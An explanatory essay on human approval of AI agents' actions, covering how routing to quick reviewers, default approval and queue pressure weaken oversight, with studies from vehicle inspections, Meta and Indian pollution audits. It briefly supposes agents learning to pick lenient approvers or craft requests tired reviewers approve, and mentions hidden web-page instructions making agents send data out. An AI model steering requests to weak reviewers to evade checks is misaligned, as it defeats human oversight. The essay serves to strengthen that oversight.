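Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

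| Arrangement | Average number of prompts | Unauthorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and passes on the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model passed all seven unauthorised actions on to people, along with three legitimate ones. People approved 46 per cent of the unauthorised actions, compared with 40 per cent when they saw every request. Removing eight harmless prompts didn't make them noticeably better at judging the rest.

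The rules did even worse. Participants could allow a type of action, forbid it or ask to decide each time, and they chose to decide each time for 81 per cent of their rules. They therefore kept the decision that developers give up in advance when they write broad permission rules, but when prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions.

Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the study took only about 11 minutes. Many of the actions also looked helpful, and most participants were happy for the agent to phone the airport without being asked. The prompts described each action in the same neutral words under all three arrangements, so participants had no sign that the model had flagged a request as doubtful.

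## How requests come to be sent to the quickest approver

The chance that a human reviewer catches an error depends on which reviewer gets the request. Routing can therefore weaken oversight by sending more of the requests to reviewers who miss more errors, even if no reviewer hurries, tires or gets careless.

### Two reviewers who never change

Suppose two engineers at the booking company can approve database changes. One answers quickly and catches 20 per cent of bad requests. The other takes longer and catches 80 per cent. If bad requests are equally common in both piles:

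catch rate = share sent to the fast reviewer × 20% + share sent to the slow reviewer × 80%

If a fast reviewer catches 20 per cent of bad requests and a slower one catches 80 per cent, together they catch 50 per cent when requests are split evenly. When 90 per cent of requests go to the fast reviewer, they catch 26 per cent (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80). If 20 requests in every 1,000 are bad, about 15 then get through instead of 10.

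The combined catch rate falls, but a manager who checks each reviewer's record would find no decline, because the fast reviewer still catches 20 per cent and the slow one 80 per cent.

The catch rate also depends on which requests go to which reviewer. If the company splits its requests evenly but nine-tenths of the bad ones go to the fast reviewer, the catch rate is again 26 per cent. That could happen if developers send routine changes to anyone and save the awkward ones for the colleague who asks the fewest questions. A company could also send 90 per cent of its requests to the fast reviewer and still catch 68 per cent of the bad ones, if four-fifths of the bad ones went to the slow reviewer. Giving most of the work to a quick reviewer is harmless, or even sensible, when the company can identify the risky requests and send them elsewhere.

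### How requests reach the fast reviewer

Requesters may choose the quickest approver themselves. A developer who needs a change approved before a five o'clock release has good reason to ask the colleague who answers in two minutes. The developer doesn't have to want a lenient review, or know that this colleague gives them. An agent that can choose its own approver might pick up the same habit if its training rewarded finishing quickly. That is speculation, but it resembles the feedback loop Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which agents learn to produce requests that tired people approve.

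Software can have the same effect if it ranks reviewers by response time. A reviewer who takes ten minutes to respond may have been at lunch or reading carefully, and the ranking penalises both equally. A ranking can also favour quick approvers without using response times. If developers have tended to choose lenient colleagues, software that learns from their past choices will recommend those colleagues.

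Some systems send a request to a group of reviewers and act on the first answer. Suppose the fast reviewer responds after 3 minutes on average and the slow one after 27, and that both times follow the exponential distribution used in the queue models. The fast reviewer then answers first 90 per cent of the time, and the catch rate is 26 per cent, even though nobody selected a reviewer.

The result is worse if a refusal leaves the request open for others to approve. A bad request then fails only if both reviewers refuse it. If their mistakes are independent, that happens 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 per cent of the time, so the two reviewers together catch fewer bad requests than the fast one would alone. Requiring both to approve would catch 84 per cent, but every request would wait for the slower answer.

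Finally, the software may pass an unanswered request to someone else. Suppose every request goes first to the slow reviewer, who decides in ten minutes on average, again with exponential times, and the software passes it to the fast reviewer if it is still undecided after five. About 61 per cent of requests are passed on, and the catch rate falls from 80 to 44 per cent. The true catch rate could be lower, because the requests that take the slow reviewer longest may well be the ones that most need careful review. This problem largely goes away if the clock stops when the reviewer opens the request.

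### Does a queue at the fast reviewer limit the damage?

A popular reviewer builds up a queue, and eventually the slow reviewer becomes the quicker choice. To see how much this helps, suppose the slow reviewer takes ten minutes per request and the fast one takes five. Each requester picks the reviewer with the shorter average time from request to decision, which is 1/(service rate − arrival rate) by the earlier formula.

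| Requests per hour | Share sent to the fast reviewer | Average time to a decision | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 10 minutes | 20% |
| 12 | 75% | 20 minutes | 35% |
| 16 | 69% | 60 minutes | 39% |

The catch rate never reaches 50 per cent, but it rises as waits get longer, because the queue pushes people towards the slower, more careful reviewer. At 12 requests an hour, an even split would take up all of the careful reviewer's time, and that reviewer's queue would never stabilise. Part of the shift towards the fast reviewer therefore reflects a shortage of careful reviewing, which no routing rule can fix.

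The queue gives no protection if the fast reviewer barely reads. Someone who approves a request in ten seconds can decide 360 an hour, and requesters would have no reason to use another reviewer until 354 requests an hour were arriving. The catch rate stays at 20 per cent in every row. A reviewer who starts by spending five minutes on each request could also end up reviewing almost this quickly, since the stopping rule implies shorter reviews when the queue grows.

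Requesters also need to know how long each queue is. If they go by reputation instead, they may keep asking the reviewer known for being fast well after the other one would answer sooner.

### Drivers who can choose their inspector

When people can choose who inspects them, inspectors can compete by being lenient, as vehicle emissions testing shows. In New York, private garages carry out the tests, and drivers can go to any licensed one. Because the state fixes the price, garages can't attract drivers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. This pleases the driver but worsens air pollution for everyone else.

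*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year. That gives garages a reason to be lenient, because a regular customer's repairs can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjustments for the car and the area. The average pass rate was 93 per cent, so one more competitor turned about one in a hundred failures into passes.

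An effect this small could easily have another cause, but several comparisons suggest leniency. At garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, and so have no customers to lose, pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbouring garages. The effect was about four times as large at new garages, which have to win customers, as at established ones.

The most convincing evidence comes from comparing older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but this also resets several indicators that the test checks. The rules allowed two reset indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so the older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

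*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area. The study compared the same vehicles and firms before and after a competitor arrived, using over 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. A new competitor raised the pass rate at existing firms by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part of the inspection rose by about 5 points from a base of 90 per cent, so firms failed half as many polluting cars. Air pollution in the affected areas rose by about 20 per cent.

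The effect in Chile was strongest where a single firm had previously inspected every car, and further competitors added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains why the effect in New York was small, since most garages there already had rivals. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many competing firms, they also found almost no effect.

This complicates the advice to shorten a queue by adding a second reviewer. That advice was based on a calculation in which both reviewers share one queue and each takes the next request. If requesters can choose their reviewer, adding a second one also lets them avoid the first.

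At approval gates, requesters resemble the drivers more closely than reviewers resemble the garages. Garages earn money from drivers who come back, whereas an engineer who reviews colleagues' requests usually earns nothing extra and may be glad to receive fewer. Reviewers therefore have less reason to become lenient, unless the company rewards them for the number of requests they clear or hires an outside firm that wants to keep the contract. But even if no reviewer becomes more lenient, requesters can send their requests to the reviewers who already are.

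The inspection studies are also about people who want to pass rather than save time. Inspections in Chile did get 26 per cent shorter after a competitor arrived, but Barahona and colleagues can't tell whether firms gave better service or inspected less carefully.

### Meta's experiments on choosing reviewers

At Meta, the author of a code change picks one or more reviewers, or a whole team, and the change can proceed once one reviewer accepts it. Software suggests up to five names. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports three randomised experiments on these suggestions, carried out in 2022 and 2023. All three measured how long a change spent waiting for or undergoing review. They also measured how long reviewers had the change open, to check that faster reviews didn't come from rubber-stamping.

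| Experiment | Participants | Main result | Total time in review | Time spent reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate and faster suggestions | 82,000 changes | Authors clicked on suggestions 27% more | No significant change | No significant change |
| Less busy reviewers moved up the list | 28,000 authors | The top suggestion's workload was 18% lower | No significant change | No significant change |
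| One person named when the author had picked only a team | 12,500 authors | Reviews finished sooner | 11.6% shorter | No significant change |

The old software relied heavily on who had last edited the code and often suggested people who had moved to other projects. The new version used how much time each candidate had spent on the author's earlier changes, how many reviews they had been assigned, and how often they had commented on or rejected changes. One of its top three suggestions took part in the review 73 per cent of the time, up from 59 per cent. The slowest tenth of suggestions took at least 0.3 seconds to appear, down from 4.4. Rigby and colleagues attribute some of the extra clicks to the faster display, because authors saw the names before they had decided whom to ask. But the experiment changed accuracy and speed together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

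Accuracy here means predicting who will review a change, not who would review it best. If authors favour lenient colleagues, software will score well by suggesting those colleagues. Rigby and colleagues make a similar point about research in this field, which usually treats the person who did the review as the right choice.

In the workload experiment, the software divided each candidate's score by a factor that grew with the time they had spent reviewing in the past week. It reordered only the five names it would have shown anyway. Tests on past data had predicted that the top candidate's workload would fall by 73 per cent, four times the actual reduction. Authors often ignored the new top name, and they chose the top candidate for 20 per cent of changes, down from 30 per cent.

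Rigby and colleagues conclude that authors skipped unsuitable reviewers and looked for someone more experienced. This is plausible, but authors who wanted an easy approval would also have skipped unfamiliar names. Either way, a company that only suggests reviewers lets the person waiting for approval choose who gives it.

Balancing the workload also failed to speed up reviews. In an earlier trial at Microsoft, a tool had shortened them by 14 to 21 per cent, but Ericsson tried a similar one on 47 changes, found no benefit and dropped it.

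The third experiment is the most useful for approval gates. When a request goes to a team, each member may assume that someone else will handle it, which psychologists call the bystander effect. Meta's software assigned the change to one of the three best candidates, chosen at random. Reviews took 11.6 per cent less time, with no sign that people read less. One developer worried that these reviews would take time away from other reviews, but Rigby and colleagues found no significant delay for changes that already had a named reviewer.

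Naming one person therefore targets the part of the wait before anyone looks at the request. It also makes it less likely that the quickest member of the team decides every request, because the choice among the top three is random. But reading time is only a rough guide to the quality of a review. Rigby and colleagues did not measure how many errors reviewers caught, so their results can't show whether naming a reviewer changed the catch rate.

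### Quick because they know the work

A quick reviewer may be the best one. An engineer who designed the bookings database can see at once that a command names the wrong table, while a colleague from another team has to look up the right one. Rigby and colleagues cite a study of WebKit, an open-source project for building web browsers, in which the more active reviewers responded sooner.

Under the stopping rule, one reviewer can be both faster and more accurate than another. In the earlier example, where delay cost $5 a minute, the reviewer spent 1.4 minutes and caught 50 per cent of errors. A reviewer who finds errors four times as quickly would spend one minute and catch 88 per cent. Sending this person more requests would shorten the wait and raise the share of errors caught.

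In Meta's new software, the strongest predictor of who would review a change was how long a candidate had spent on the same author's earlier work. It accounted for 34 per cent of the model's predictive power, compared with 5 per cent for having written changes to the files in question. Someone who has read a colleague's work for months knows where that colleague tends to go wrong, but may also trust them too much.

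Because response times alone can't distinguish an expert from a rubber-stamper, a better test is to plant errors and count how many each reviewer catches. If each reviewer gets ten, one who catches 20 per cent would find about two and one who catches 80 per cent would find about eight, a gap that chance would rarely erase. Telling a reviewer who catches 50 per cent from one who catches 60 per cent would take hundreds of planted errors.

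### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, several news outlets reported that Amazon had instead restricted who could approve changes made with AI. Its shopping website had suffered four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour outage that kept customers from checking out. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which drew on the Financial Times, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted code changes.

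In a public statement, Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools "false". It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal page, and that none involved code written by AI. Amazon also denies that junior and mid-level engineers need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

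Amazon does seem to have planned some extra checks. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the temporary measures covered about 335 systems. These accounts are compatible with Amazon's denial if the extra checks applied to all changes to those systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI.

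None of these reports shows how much longer changes took to approve, or whether the checks caught more errors. The queue formulas can at least show how much delay a senior sign-off rule might add. Suppose six engineers share 30 requests an hour, and each request takes five minutes to review. The average wait before review is about four seconds. If only the three senior engineers may approve requests, the wait rises to seven minutes. If AI tools then raise the volume to 35 requests an hour, the wait reaches 57 minutes, compared with nine seconds if all six could still approve.

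In return, the company might get much better reviews. If the senior engineers catch 80 per cent of bad requests and the others 20 per cent, the rule raises the catch rate from 50 to 80 per cent, provided the longer queue doesn't make the senior engineers hurry. Seniority is only a rough guide to how well someone catches errors, though, and a requester who can choose among the senior engineers can still choose the most lenient one.

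### Is this happening with AI agents?

There is no direct evidence that organisations send AI agents' requests to quicker approvers because waiting is costly. The studies of vehicle inspections show that people avoid inspectors who fail them, and the Meta experiments show that authors override suggestions they don't like, but neither measured what happens when an agent is waiting.

The closest data concern code changes that go in without review, which is the quickest form of approval. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites figures from the software analytics company Faros AI, which followed 22,000 developers as their teams went from low to high use of AI. The median review took more than five times as long, and the number of changes that went in without any review rose by 31.3 per cent. Osmani's explanation is that reviewers couldn't keep up. The figures fit that explanation, but they don't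 show who reviewed the remaining changes.

The rise in approvals without comment at the company that He and colleagues studied could have two causes. Reviewers across the company might have begun approving more changes without comment, or more changes might have gone to reviewers who rarely comment. Retraining or resting the reviewers could help in the first case but would not address the cause in the second.

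A company could use its approval logs to find out whether requesters choose reviewers for knowledge or for speed, provided the logs record who was eligible to decide each request as well as who decided it. If requesters choose for knowledge, a reviewer's share of requests should depend mainly on the subject. If they choose for speed, a fast reviewer's share should rise before a release or during an outage, even for subjects that reviewer doesn't know well. The company could also let requesters choose their approver in a random half of cases, assign one in the other half, and compare how many planted errors get through.

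## Making a pause cheaper

If waiting cost less, people would have less reason to hurry a reviewer, remove an approval gate or look for a quicker approver. In the booking company's half-hour wait, an idle colleague cost $30, the review $2, and reloading the agent's session $1 to $2. Engineers can reduce all three costs, but the easiest changes save the least money.

### Billing that stops during a pause

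A program waiting for an answer normally occupies a computer, and the cloud provider charges for that time. To avoid the charge, the developer has to save the program's state, shut the program down and restart it when the answer arrives. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, began offering this in December 2025 as "durable functions" on Lambda, its service for running programs on demand (AWS, 2025).

AWS's *Lambda durable functions* describes the method as dividing a program into steps and saving the result of each step as it finishes. The program shuts down at an approval gate and can stay shut down for up to a year. When the reviewer answers, Lambda runs the program again from the first line but uses the saved results instead of repeating completed steps, so a program that had already charged a customer's card wouldn't charge it again.

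AWS gives the example of an insurer that processes a million claims a month, where each claim waits seven days for a person to review it. The Lambda bill comes to $490.46, of which $421.34 pays for the 32 seconds of active computing per claim. Storing the saved data during the seven-day wait costs $3.64 for all million claims. If Lambda charged for the wait at the rate for active computing, the bill would exceed $8 million, or about $8 per claim.

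The booking company's developer might use the approval settings in Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service. The service charges $0.08 per session-hour, but only while a session is running. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, when a session goes idle, the service saves the agent's entire working environment, including its files and installed software. It keeps the conversation history until the developer deletes the session.

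Some charges remain:

| | AWS Lambda | Anthropic Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|
| During the wait | $0.15 per gigabyte per month for saved data | No running-time charge |
| On resumption | Computing time for the rerun, plus $0.20 per million requests | Running time, plus tokens at the usual rates |

A developer who runs an agent on Lambda also pays the model's provider for tokens, so with either service, a late answer can mean paying to rebuild an expired KV cache.

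Free idle time saves 4 cents on a half-hour wait on Anthropic's service, far less than the $1 to $2 it costs to reload a long session. It matters more for very long waits, because a company can leave a request open over a weekend without the bill growing. But it doesn't help a colleague who can't work until the change is made.

A saved agent may also resume with an approval that no longer matches its work. For example, an agent might edit a code change after a reviewer has approved it but before putting it into use. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann et al., 2026) proposes giving the password for the final action to a separate program instead of the agent. That program records a digital fingerprint of what the reviewer approved, along with the evidence shown and the version of the approval policy, and blocks the action if the work has changed after approval.

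The check makes long pauses safer, but any change to the work requires another review. The check can't detect changes other people make to the database, so the agent still has to look for those before it runs the command.

### Working ahead of the answer

An agent waiting for a reviewer can switch to another task, but this saves little if idle agents cost nothing. The company could start a second agent for the other task instead, and either way the blocked task would finish no sooner. To finish it sooner, the agent has to keep working on it before the reviewer answers.

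Processors have long done something similar, by starting on instructions before they know whether the program will need them. *TomasuLLM* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents that wait for builds and tests. A drafted action runs in a private copy of the files, and its results become visible to the task only after the software has validated them. Applied to an approval gate, the process would go like this:

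1. When the agent asks for approval, the system makes an isolated copy of the files and test data.
2. The agent carries out the requested action in the copy and continues as if the reviewer had said yes.
3. If the reviewer approves, the system performs the real action, checks that the result matches the copy, and applies the later work.
4. If the reviewer refuses, the system deletes the copy and returns the agent's history to the point where it asked.

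*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always roll back an agent's context by cutting off its end, but can only partly reverse changes to the outside world. Neither kind of reversal recovers the tokens and time already used.

Suppose reviewers approve 95 per cent of requests and take 30 minutes to answer. An agent that stops loses all 30 minutes. An agent that works ahead wastes its effort only after a refusal:

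average waste = 5% × 30 minutes = 1.5 minutes

The other 28.5 minutes are useful. In Anthropic's pricing example, an hour-long coding session on Claude Opus 5.5 costs 58 cents. At that rate, the wasted work would cost about 1.5 cents per request on average, which is small if it spares a colleague half an hour of waiting.

A guess that a reviewer will say yes is also much more likely to be right than the guesses these systems usually make. In *Speculate with Memory* (2026), a small model correctly predicts an agent's next action about 28 per cent of the time at first and just over half the time once it has gained experience. The method is still worthwhile because the software can discard wrong guesses without affecting the result.

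The more pending approvals an agent's work depends on, the more likely that work is to be discarded. If each request independently has a 95 per cent chance of approval, work that depends on five requests has a 77 per cent chance of being kept, and work that depends on ten has a 60 per cent chance.

Working ahead also saves no more time than the remaining work would take. The booking company's agent asks to change the database at the end of its job, when it has almost nothing left to prepare. It would save more time by sending the request as soon as it has written the command, then testing the rest of the code while the engineer reviews the request. This needs no isolated copy, but the engineer would have to decide without the final test results.

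### Actions that nobody can take back

An isolated copy works for files and databases because the agent can change it without affecting anyone, but sending an email has no equivalent. *Cordon* (2026) holds back outside effects until the system commits the whole set of changes, so the agent could write the email, but it wouldn't go out until then. The agent would have to stop if its next step depended on the customer's reply. *AOSpec* (2026) rules out working ahead on any action whose effects the system can't isolate.

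Many of the tools that agents use can take such actions. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools into five classes by how fully someone could reverse their effects. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 fell into the least recoverable class. That class includes anything meant to deliver content to outsiders, since readers can remember a public message after it is deleted.

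These labels are provisional. When Sufi rated a sample of 148 tools with an AI system's help, only 75 ratings matched the original labels, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a less recoverable class. The count also doesn't measure how often agents use each tool, and a coding agent might edit files all day but send only one email.

Undoing a change that looks reversible can erase other people's work if they have kept working since. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved file after an agent's edit wiped out a colleague's later changes. Removing a table that the agent had added could also delete a row someone else had since put in it, while leaving the database looking exactly as it had at the start. Merging the versions preserved both sets of edits when they were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits. The same conflicts can arise when prepared work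 is merged back into the original after a long wait.

### Finished work makes refusal expensive

Preparing ahead can put pressure on the reviewer, because a refusal would throw away a finished result. Suppose the agent has 30 minutes of work left after the gate, and would need ten more to find another method if the reviewer refused.

| | Time to result after approval | Time to result after refusal | Extra delay from refusing |
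|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stops and waits | 30 minutes | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Agent has prepared the rest | None | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |

If each minute of delay costs $1, working ahead raises the cost of a refusal from $10 to $40. A reviewer who weighs that cost against a $1,000 loss would then refuse a request only if its chance of error were above 4 per cent, rather than 1 per cent, even though the action is no safer. This prediction comes from arithmetic, and real reviewers might be swayed more, since people dislike wasting finished work, or less, if they don't know the work exists.

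The company could therefore show the reviewer what the requested action did in the isolated copy, to help them judge it, but hide the follow-on work until they decide. It could also have the agent prepare for a refusal. *IdleSpec* (2026) uses idle time to draft two kinds of plan, one for continuing after success and one for recovery. With an alternative ready, the agent would lose less time after a refusal.

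### Asking once, at the start

Preparing ahead still leaves the reviewer with the same number of questions to answer. Asking fewer questions reduces both the reviewer's work and the waiting, as long as the remaining questions cover the actions that matter.

One approach is to have a person approve the agent's plan and then let the agent carry it out. Anthropic's training material for Claude Code describes the engineer revising and approving the plan, after which auto mode applies the edits without further prompts. xAI's coding agent keeps its plan review even when the user has turned on automatic approval for every individual action.

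Plan review is well timed because the agent proposes a plan shortly after the person assigns the task, when they are probably still at the keyboard. A command may need approval an hour later, when they are in a meeting. People also reject plans far more often than commands, so they seem to give plans more thought. But a sensible plan can still lead to a command that names the wrong database, so the company would need to keep a separate approval step for the production change.

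Whether an agent has to ask can also depend on where it acts. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, agents can edit files in the user's own project folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because they could loosen their own permissions by changing their settings there. Every computing job they submit also needs confirmation.

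Choosing more carefully which actions need approval can catch more problems without increasing the number of requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs under different approval rules. Under a simple rule, the agent needed approval for every action that changed something. Their alternative also depended on what the agent had already read. Once the agent had opened a web page, where an attacker might have hidden instructions, it needed approval for any action that could send data to an unapproved destination.

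| Rule | Questions in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions that triggered a question |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every change | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Also consider what the agent has read | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

Nine extra questions covered 11 more attacks. The replay measures only whether the rule would have stopped the agent to ask, so a careless reviewer could still have approved all 29. The runs also came from an old model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which made about seven tool calls per harmless run. A long coding session today would produce many more questions.

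### Grouping requests and reusing answers

A reviewer who answers several requests in one sitting loses less time to interruptions. Suppose six requests arrive per hour and each interruption takes five minutes of the reviewer's time. Checking the queue every half hour instead of responding to each request cuts the time lost from 30 minutes an hour to 10, which saves $20 if the reviewer's time costs $1 a minute. But each request waits about 15 minutes longer, or 90 minutes in total, so grouping is worthwhile only if a minute of waiting costs less than about 22 cents per request on average. If an idle colleague also costs $1 a minute, grouping is worthwhile only when fewer than about one request in five leaves somebody idle. Urgent requests should go to the reviewer immediately.

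Anthropic's hosted service lets developers send several confirmations together. This also makes it easy to approve actions without reviewing them. Anthropic's sample code for the feature, for example, approves every pending action in a short loop. In the tool ratings, Sufi approved 139 of the AI system's suggestions in batches. Some suggestions were wrong, including one that treated a browser tool as read-only although it could write to a file. Reviewers should therefore be able to refuse one request in a group without delaying the rest.

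The company can also reuse an earlier answer. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, a past approval can be reused only if the normalised details match exactly, the policy hasn't changed and the original reviewer still has the authority to approve. This is much narrower than a "don't ask again" option, which can cover commands nobody has seen yet.

Reusing a past review decision only when the new case matches exactly may save little work, because two code changes are rarely identical. When Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 records of code review, translation and writing assistance, the number of reviews avoided varied by type of work. In translation, disagreement with people's recorded decisions increased, and they traced the increase to one rule that skipped review more broadly than exact matching would. Exact matching is probably most useful for routine operations that recur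 unchanged.

### How many questions can reviewers handle?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an agent ask a human if its chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a limit. None of these conditions depends on how many people are available to answer, so a company that adds agents without changing them can overload its reviewers.

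To avoid this, the company can start from its reviewing capacity:

questions allowed per run = requests reviewers can handle per hour / agent runs per hour

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each question can handle six an hour without a long queue. Waghmare and Sufi's rule produced an average of 1.57 questions per harmless run, so one reviewer could support about four runs an hour. To support ten runs an hour, the company has to cut the average to 0.6 questions per run or add reviewers.

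The company could make that cut by raising the threshold, so that the agent stops asking about the least risky actions first. But if the threshold rises whenever reviewers are busy, even the riskiest actions could eventually go through unreviewed. A safer rule would use capacity to set the threshold only for recoverable actions. If there are more irreversible actions than reviewers can handle, the company needs more reviewers or fewer agents.

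### When nobody answers

Every approval gate needs a rule for silence, and the choice determines who pays for a reviewer's absence.

| Rule | What happens to a harmless request | What happens to a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The agent has to ask again or find another way | Blocked |
| Hold | The delay continues | Blocked until someone reviews it |
| Approve | Goes ahead without further delay | Goes ahead unexamined |

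Anthropic's hosted service holds requests indefinitely. An AWS sample program for handling orders gives the approver three minutes, then ends without processing the order.

Some coding agents approve their own plans by default. Cognition's agent Devin waits 30 seconds for feedback and then proceeds, unless the user has told it to wait for approval (*Interactive Planning*). Google's agent Jules also approves its plan on a timer if the user navigates away (*Reviewing plans & giving feedback*). Thirty seconds is hardly enough to read a detailed plan. In the experiment on better prompts, people took a median of 39 seconds to judge a single well-documented action.

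Approval by default is easier to defend for a coding plan than for a production change, because a person can still reject the code before anyone uses it. Google has also added a second agent that criticises plans no person has approved. *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5 per cent reduction in task failure rates. If that is a relative reduction, a failure rate of 20 per cent would fall to about 18. That is useful, but it does not replace requiring approval before a dangerous action.

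For a riskier request, the company can compare the cost of holding it with the expected loss from letting it through. If 2 per cent of requests contain an error that costs the company $1,000, approving a request unread costs $20 on average. If delay costs 10 cents a minute, holding the request costs more than $20 after 200 minutes. But if each error also costs customers $9,000, the total expected loss is $200, and holding the request is worthwhile for up to 33 hours. Holding a request from 6 p.m. until 9 a.m. costs $90. The company would save money by approving it at once, but its customers would be better off if it waited, assuming the morning review catches any error.

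Governments have tried approval by silence too. In Texas, a developer who wants to divide land into lots must file a map called a plat. A law passed by the Texas Legislature (2019) gives the city 30 days to approve the plat, approve it with conditions or turn it down. If the city does none of these, the plat is approved automatically. An earlier version of the rule also treated silence as approval. Ramos and Killen (2020), in *HB 3167*, report complaints that some local governments had avoided automatic approval by denying applications with generic comments that didn't fully explain what was wrong. To prevent this, the 2019 law recognises a denial only if it follows a set procedure.

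A reviewer of agents' requests could do the same. If requests are approved automatically after five minutes, a cautious reviewer with no time to read them might refuse them all with "needs more detail". The agents would then revise and resend their requests, adding to the queue that left the reviewer no time to read.

In France, a 2013 reform made an authority's silence count as acceptance in principle. According to a French Sénat summary of a later bill, the reform brought more procedures under the rule, but its many exceptions made the law harder to understand. One objection to extending the rule without hiring more staff, made in an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, was that officials who lacked time to assess an application would end up accepting it. The same objection applies to approval gates that approve by default, where cutting reviewing staff lets more requests through unread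 without lengthening waiting times.

### Do cheaper pauses lengthen the queue?

When a paused agent costs almost nothing, people have less reason to limit how many they start. Cognition suggests starting several Devin sessions at the beginning of the day and returning around lunch to code changes that are ready for review. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* describes a customer, the software company Notion, whose users can run dozens of tasks in parallel. Pausing each task may be cheap, but reviewing them all takes people's time.

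The extra requests can outweigh the savings. If a reviewer spends exactly five minutes on each of 10 requests an hour, and delay costs 10 cents a minute per request, an extra minute of review costs $2.85, including the delay to other requests. If cheaper pauses halve the cost of delay but attract one more request an hour, the extra minute costs $4.63 because it holds up a much longer queue. The reviewer is then under more pressure to hurry than before. The cost of delay would have to fall by about three-quarters to cancel the effect of that one additional request.

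Working ahead can add to the problem, because an agent that keeps working in an isolated copy may reach a second gate and send another request before the first is answered.

The objection is weaker if the only change is to make idle time free, since saving 4 cents per half hour is unlikely to persuade anyone to start more agents. It also doesn't apply if the company would have run the same number of agents anyway. If cheaper pauses do lead to more work, the company can cap the number of pending requests and, when the cap is reached, delay new tasks that are likely to need approval. Those tasks still wait, but no agent has yet done work on them that a refusal would waste.

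## Protecting reviewers from pressure to hurry

Even when pauses are cheaper, reviewers still face some pressure to hurry if the developer who wants the answer picks them, or if a manager counts only their decisions per hour. An organisation can change who chooses reviewers, who pays them and what it rewards. The best evidence that such changes work comes from pollution audits in India.

### Auditors the plant doesn't choose

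In 1996, a court in Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. On paper, the regulator could close a plant or revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate.

Plants could buy a favorable report. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a thorough audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants paid about 24,000 on average, and some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors probably took no measurements.

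The researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 plants in a reformed scheme for 2009 and 2010, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Independent experts repeated the measurements after 20 per cent of visits, typically within a week.
- In the second year, the most accurate third of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate third 35,000.

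The clearest sign of false reporting was a cluster of readings just below the legal limit. The table shows the share of dust and soot readings that fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Independent rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed scheme | 39% | 14% |

The reform cut the excess of readings just below the limit from 54 percentage points to 25, though the first figure is 60 in the study's text. The academic version, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, adds that auditors falsely passed far fewer plants under the reform. About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed scheme were also emitting lower concentrations of pollutants than the others.

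Inspecting plants more often had less effect on its own. In a second part of the experiment, retired officials doubled the number of government inspections at a randomly chosen half of the plants, from two a year to four. The officials cited more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. Duflo and colleagues think this is because an inspection was still several steps away from any penalty.

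The main difficulty in copying the reform is that it changed several things at once. The fund paid nearly twice the usual price, so auditors may have become more accurate partly because they could afford the laboratory tests. A company can't tell from this experiment whether random assignment would be enough without the extra money or the rechecks. The pressure on reviewers also differs, because plants wanted low readings, whereas a developer waiting for approval mainly wants a quick answer.

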